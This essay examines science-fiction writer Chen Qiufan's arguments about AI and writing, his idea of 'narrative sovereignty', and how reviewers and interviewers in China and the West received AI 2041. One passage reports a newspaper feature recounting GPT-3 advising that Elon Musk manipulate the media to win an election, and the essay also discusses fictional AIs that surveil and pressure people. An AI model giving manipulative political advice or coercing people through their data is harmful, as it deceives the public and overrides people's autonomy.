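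In the journal article he calls this "narrative sovereignty". He adapts the term from data sovereignty and cultural sovereignty to mean autonomy and a voice in how people talk about technology. He argues that Western writers have long supplied the basic ideas, from Jules Verne's submarine and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Neal Stephenson's metaverse. He describes Chinese stories about AI as a strategic need in the contest over culture and the direction of technology.

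This is quite a change from November 2023, when he complained to McConnell that people were trapped in thinking as nation-states. The article opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping, and Chen signs it as a deputy head of the Chinese Writers Association's science-fiction committee. He has said that he changes his pitch with the listener, so the difference may reflect the readership more than a change of mind.

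His concern is also based on the training data for GPT models, which he writes was more than 90% English and less than 3% Chinese. An AI writing dialogue for a Chinese family may therefore reflect Western individualism and leave out Confucian ideas about the group. He takes the figures from a 2020 paper on GPT-3, so they don't describe newer Chinese models such as DeepSeek, which he uses. His proposed remedies include fair compensation for data in many languages, cross-cultural ethical standards, and reviewers from several cultures who would help train and evaluate models.

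The reviewers are the closest Chen comes to a procedure for choosing values. But he treats each culture as having a single view, when people within a culture often disagree. In "The Golden Elephant", for example, an AI that deferred to the tradition of caste would keep the young woman away from Sahej. Somebody would have to choose which parts of a tradition the AI should respect, and the people harmed may not be among the reviewers.

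### The writer's job

In 2026 Chen's published comments were mostly about writing. In an April video interview, summarized in China Daily's *Embracing Cultures* (2026), he argued that AI could handle wording but not replicate a person's life experience and emotions. He had made a similar point in 2023, when he told Qu and Liu that working with AI made him draw more on his childhood memories. A companion clip, China Daily's *Beyond algorithm* (2026), added that AI keeps to what is probable and that a writer's job is to be the outlier.

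His descriptions of working with AI had become more combative. In the 2025 article AI is a collaborator and even part of an "extended mind". He asked it for ideas about the predicament of future writers, received fifteen outlines and developed one into the short story "The Magic Brush". But in the version that Zhu (2026), in *When literature meets AI*, tells, he and DeepSeek took turns writing sentences, and he deliberately went against its suggestions. He called AI "an extremely powerful engine of mediocrity". Both accounts could be true of different stages. (Zhu dates the experiment to autumn 2025, which is probably too late, because Chen's article already describes the story and seems to come from the middle of that year.)

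The argument from probability is weaker than it sounds. A language model gives each possible next word a score, zᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature setting. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable word, and at a higher one it picks unlikely words more often. Outliers are therefore easy to produce, but many will be nonsense, like some of the passages from Chen's 2017 program. Recognizing the good ones is harder. Chen thinks people do this by drawing on their lives, which may be true, but models' use of probabilities doesn't show that they can't learn to do it another way.

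By September 2026 he was telling Li that AI-generated text was "too smooth", like glass without fingerprints, and that good literature needed friction. In November, at a symposium in Moscow, he told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that AI might become a great science-fiction writer, but not within ten years. He said it had no intentions of its own and could not take on a task without instructions. This is a minor obstacle, since many good books began as commissions and AI agents can already work through long tasks, making many decisions along the way. The headline of 中新网's *作家陈楸帆：好的故事很难由AI写出来* (2026), from 4 December, cites him as saying that a good story is hard for AI to write.

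Chen expects AI to surpass most experts, but he thinks it will take at least another decade to surpass great writers. Few people earn a living as great writers, though, and much paid writing is closer to the advertising and marketing work Chen used to do, where clients may be happy with smooth, predictable text.

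## How Chinese and Western audiences responded

English-language reviewers mostly liked *AI 2041* but disagreed about how inviting the future it depicts is. Chinese-language reviews are much harder to find. Little record exists in either language of how audiences reacted to Chen's talks, apart from one academic panel and what Chen says readers told him.

### Reviews of the book

Readers usually see the best-known newspapers' praise as blurbs. Penguin Random House Canada quotes the *New York Times* ("dazzling") and the *Wall Street Journal* ("inspired collaboration"), and lists the book as one of the year's best according to the *Journal*, the *Washington Post* and the *Financial Times*. The *New York Times* review, by Amal El-Mohtar, ran on 5 December 2021, according to the bibliographic site Author Wars. Adjectives chosen by a publisher are weak evidence of what reviewers thought of the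 book's arguments, so longer reviews are more useful.

In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, published in the science-fiction magazine *Locus*, Wolfe (2022) wrote that he was usually skeptical of pairing stories with factual essays, but that this book won him over, partly because Lee writes about a technology's potential while Chen finds the problems. He liked "The Holy Driver" less. In that story, a young Sri Lankan learns to drive cars by remote control. Lee uses it to discuss the benefits of self-driving cars, but its hero takes over from the AI and foils a terrorist attack with maneuvers that reminded Wolfe of a *Fast and Furious* film. Wolfe also thought some of the exposition could almost have come from Lee's essays.

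Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity’s Many Possible AI Futures*, complained that Chen tells rather than shows. When a virtual-reality program helps the boy Silver Sparrow understand other people, for example, the narrator simply reports that he feels more connected to the world. Robbins, writing for the English-language magazine *The World of Chinese*, still thought the book worked well as a primer. He liked its range of characters, who include a gay Nigerian man and a boy on the autism spectrum. (He also called Chen an engineer turned writer, which is wrong.)

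Robbins's more serious objection was political. He credited Lee with raising privacy and manipulation, but said the book left out corrupt tyrants who might use AI to entrench themselves. Writing from Shenzhen, he described China's "Sharp Eyes" surveillance program and property companies that had secretly collected customers' biometric data. Chen was less reticent in person four months later, when he warned Haime about governments gaining control over private data, though he did not name China's government.

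Pieranni, writing in the Italian newspaper *il manifesto* (*Chinese perspectives on an inevitable fate*), called both authors optimists but thought Chen's stories made the risks of uncontrolled technology clear. He took this as support for regulating AI's uses now, before it is known where the technology will lead.

"Dreaming of Plenitude" shows how reviewers could disagree so much about the book's tone. It follows a caregiver in Australia and an aging scientist with early Alzheimer's, in a society that AI has made rich. Zhao (2022), in the *Hong Kong Review of Books*, saw AI helping to end poverty. Wolfe called the story one of the book's best because of its characters. Hernandez looked at the society's money, which includes a "Basic Life Card" that pays for necessities but restricts purchases so that people don't spend the credits on alcohol or opioids. An AI also uses a wristband to score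 people's empathy as they deal with others, and pays them in "Moola", which moves high scorers up job-search listings. Hernandez thought other writers could easily have made a dystopia out of such details.

Chen had told Haime that his readers were similarly split, but he didn't say who they were or how many found the book dark rather than optimistic.

"AI 2041" averages roughly 3.8 out of five on Goodreads across about 5,600 ratings, two-thirds of them four or five stars. That is a decent score, but it comes from people who chose to rate the book, and it covers Chen's stories and Lee's essays together.

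### Prizes, sales and classrooms

Campus published the German translation, *KI 2041*, in 2022, and it won that year's German Business Book Prize, according to the LAS Art Foundation's profile of Chen. Because the prize is for business books, it is better evidence that business readers found the book useful than that they admired the fiction.

Chen told Qu and Liu in November 2023 that *AI 2041* had sold more than 100,000 copies worldwide and that its rights had sold in over twenty languages. He said that most Chinese literature in translation sells between a few hundred and a few thousand copies, mainly to specialists and libraries, and that the French edition of *Waste Tide* had sold a little over 5,000.

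*AI 2041* was an unusual translation. Chen wrote the stories in Chinese, but he and Lee aimed the book at the global market from the start, and the English edition came out before the mainland Chinese one. Lee also already had a *New York Times* bestseller, *AI Superpowers*. The book clearly reached far more people than most Chinese fiction does, but it's unclear how many of them bought it for Chen's stories.

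Chen also said that many schools in America and Europe, and universities such as Stanford, assigned the book. He didn't name any courses or say whether students read the stories, the essays or both. A class that read only Lee's essays wouldn't be evidence for Chen's belief that fiction can teach people about technology.

Chen had met many European readers that autumn in Italy, Spain, Germany and France. He said most were very interested in Chinese culture, but that the books available to them, such as stories set in rural China, were far from their daily lives. Younger readers wanted to know what young people in China were thinking. However, people who come to hear a Chinese novelist are probably more curious about China than other Europeans are.

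### The charge of techno-utopia

The abstract for Chen's online panel at the London university SOAS says that some people praised the book's mixture of stories and prophecy, while others accused the collaboration of deliberately promoting a techno-utopia and "rationalizing the operation of data exploitation". It does not name the accusers.

One panelist, Virginia Conn, had recently reviewed the book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. The review's title, *The Tyranny of Neutrality in "AI 2041"*, suggests that she objected to treating technology as neutral. The other panelists were Paola Iovene, who has written a book on literature and anticipation in contemporary China, and Mia Chen Ma, a doctoral student at SOAS. There is a recording of the panel, but no transcript or published summary of the panelists' arguments or Chen's reply.

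Much of the evidence for the charge comes from the stories themselves. The Moola scheme requires an AI to constantly monitor people's dealings with one another, and the scheme soon becomes corrupt. According to Hernandez, "AI 2041" attributes this to a "design flaw" that human virtue is expected to overcome. That explanation suggests that a better version would be fine, and ignores whether anyone should collect such data at all.

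Lee's commentary on "The Golden Elephant" has a similar weakness. The insurer in that story tracks a whole family's data, including the teenage daughter's, and keeps adjusting the premiums to make them comply. Wolfe says Lee treats this as a lesson about AI that pursues a narrow goal too single-mindedly. The natural remedy would then be to give the AI a broader goal, but the insurer could do that and still collect just as much data about the girl.

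Lee introduces every story and comments on it afterward. This framing is central to the most direct scholarly criticism of the book, by Walton (2024) in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*. Walton calls Chen a "cautious techno-optimist" and argues that Lee's enthusiasm for technical solutions effectively rewrites the stories, playing down any criticism Chen put into them.

Walton also quotes Kate Crawford, author of *Atlas of AI*, who argues that datasets can pass as purely technical while containing political choices. If so, it is too simple to say that AI is only as corrupt as the people who shape it, which is how Hernandez reads the book. With Moola, for example, somebody has to decide which behavior counts as compassionate, even if its designers are honest. People who want jobs will then learn that behavior, and the score will increasingly measure how well they have learned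 it.

The word "deliberately" is harder to justify, because wanting readers to feel hopeful about AI is different from wanting them to accept exploitation. Chen and Lee chose a hopeful tone on purpose, Lee makes his living investing in AI, and Penguin prints endorsements of the book from the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce. These are good reasons to read Lee's essays with some suspicion. But Chen was open about wanting to encourage people, and he also proposed ways to limit what companies could do with personal data.

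The reviews are also some evidence against Walton's claim about rewriting. Wolfe, Pieranni and Hernandez all noticed the dangers in Chen's stories, even with Lee's essays alongside them. But they are experienced readers, and a student who reads the book as a textbook may be more likely to treat Lee's essay as the answer to the story. A teacher could test this by giving one class only the stories and another the whole book, then asking both what went wrong in the story set in Mumbai.

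Walton argues that most recent science fiction about AI still focuses on whether machines can feel or will rebel, which distracts from harms that machine learning already causes, such as surveillance and heavy energy use. Walton counts *AI 2041* among the exceptions because it deals with machine learning as it actually exists.

Like Walton, Chen dislikes the rebellious robots, but mainly because they make people afraid of technology. Walton objects that they distract people from better reasons to be afraid. Chen shares some of Walton's worries. He told Haime that AI computing used enormous amounts of energy, mostly from fossil fuels, and that this worked against China's goal of carbon neutrality by 2060. He also thought science fiction had become too conservative because it was not inventing new ways to organize society.

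### The Chinese-language record

Chen had won nearly every science-fiction award in China before *AI 2041* came out, according to *Wired*, so it is surprising how little Chinese comment on the book turned up. Searches in Chinese found no full mainland review, no award for the book, no rating on Douban, the main Chinese site for reader ratings, and nothing on how readers received the Taiwan edition. Chinese readers may still have discussed the book, because much Chinese discussion of books happens on apps such as WeChat, which outside search engines cover poorly.

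On 13 February 2023, the mainland newspaper *Qingdao Daily* ran a feature called 与人工智能聊天时，我们聊些什么 ("What we talk about when we chat with AI"). It described excitement and unease about the newly released ChatGPT, and offered a reading list that included *AI 2041* and Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*.

The feature picked out a passage in *AI 2041* about GPT-3, an earlier language model from ChatGPT's maker. A journalist had asked the model how Elon Musk could ensure he won a US presidential election. Its answer was to manipulate the media so that people would think him a great leader, which the feature described as a sound answer. The feature also repeated Lee's 80% estimate without examining how he had arrived at it.

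It raised privacy as well. It explained the book's "trusted AI", which would decide whether a map app should get a user's location or a shopping site a home address. Both examples are about companies, and the feature did not discuss what the state might do with the same data. It admired "The Isle of Happiness" for asking whether abundance makes people happy and leaving the question open. As a reading guide, it had no particular reason to look for faults. (It sets the stories in 2042, twenty years after the Chinese edition.)

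The publicity for Lee's Tencent Cloud talk in May 2022 covered similar topics. According to SegmentFault, these were whether AI would deepen bias, take people's jobs or help them find happiness, and whether traditional companies could share in the gains. The organizers evidently expected these topics to interest engineers, but the publicity doesn't show what the engineers thought of the book.

Zhao's review is in English, but it gives the view of a reader in mainland China. Zhao teaches literature and writing at a high school in Shenzhen and published the review in June 2022, just after Shanghai's long lockdown. "Contactless Love" seemed to Zhao to have more or less predicted the city's tracking technology and neighborhood controls. In Zhao's reading, AI in the story both enforces the authorities' rules and helps people escape the harshest of them. The story shows people distrusting each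 other, but also accepting hardship for others. Zhao found the book's hope that technology will rescue people lovely, and ended by asking whether it was wishful thinking.

### What interviewers asked

Five of Haime's eleven questions for *The Wire China* were about China's technology rules, its strength in AI, Xinjiang, or whether others should cooperate with China. Another was about how people could keep their privacy. Qu and Liu asked six main questions in their interview, which *The World of Chinese* published jointly with a Chinese publishing trade journal. Three were about readers or publishing abroad, and none were about privacy or the government's use of AI.

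This coverage is weak evidence that Westerners worry about surveillance and Chinese people about book sales. A trade journal for publishers will naturally ask how to sell books, and newspapers in China have obvious reasons not to ask about Xinjiang, whatever their readers think. Robbins, writing in *The World of Chinese*, also discussed tyrants and surveillance.

English-language interviewers had varied interests too. The notes for one podcast episode on Podbean list questions about Chinese religion, psychedelics, the meaning of life and New Year rituals in the Chaoshan region, where Chen grew up. The International Science Council asked mainly about scientists' responsibilities and how to make AI more ethical.

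Timing explains some of the difference. Haime's interview appeared almost ten months before ChatGPT came out. The *Global Times* and *China Daily* pieces date from 2026, when whether AI could replace novelists was an obvious question for a novelist in any country. Chen's argument for a distinctively Chinese account of technology is best documented in his own 2025 essays, so it is weak evidence of what interested Chinese interviewers.

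Questions can still lead Chen to say things he doesn't usually say. Straight after the exchange about Xinjiang, Haime asked him about the state of Chinese science fiction. Chen complained that too little of it dealt with minorities, gender and ethnic issues, and said writers should use the genre to uncover "hidden realities".
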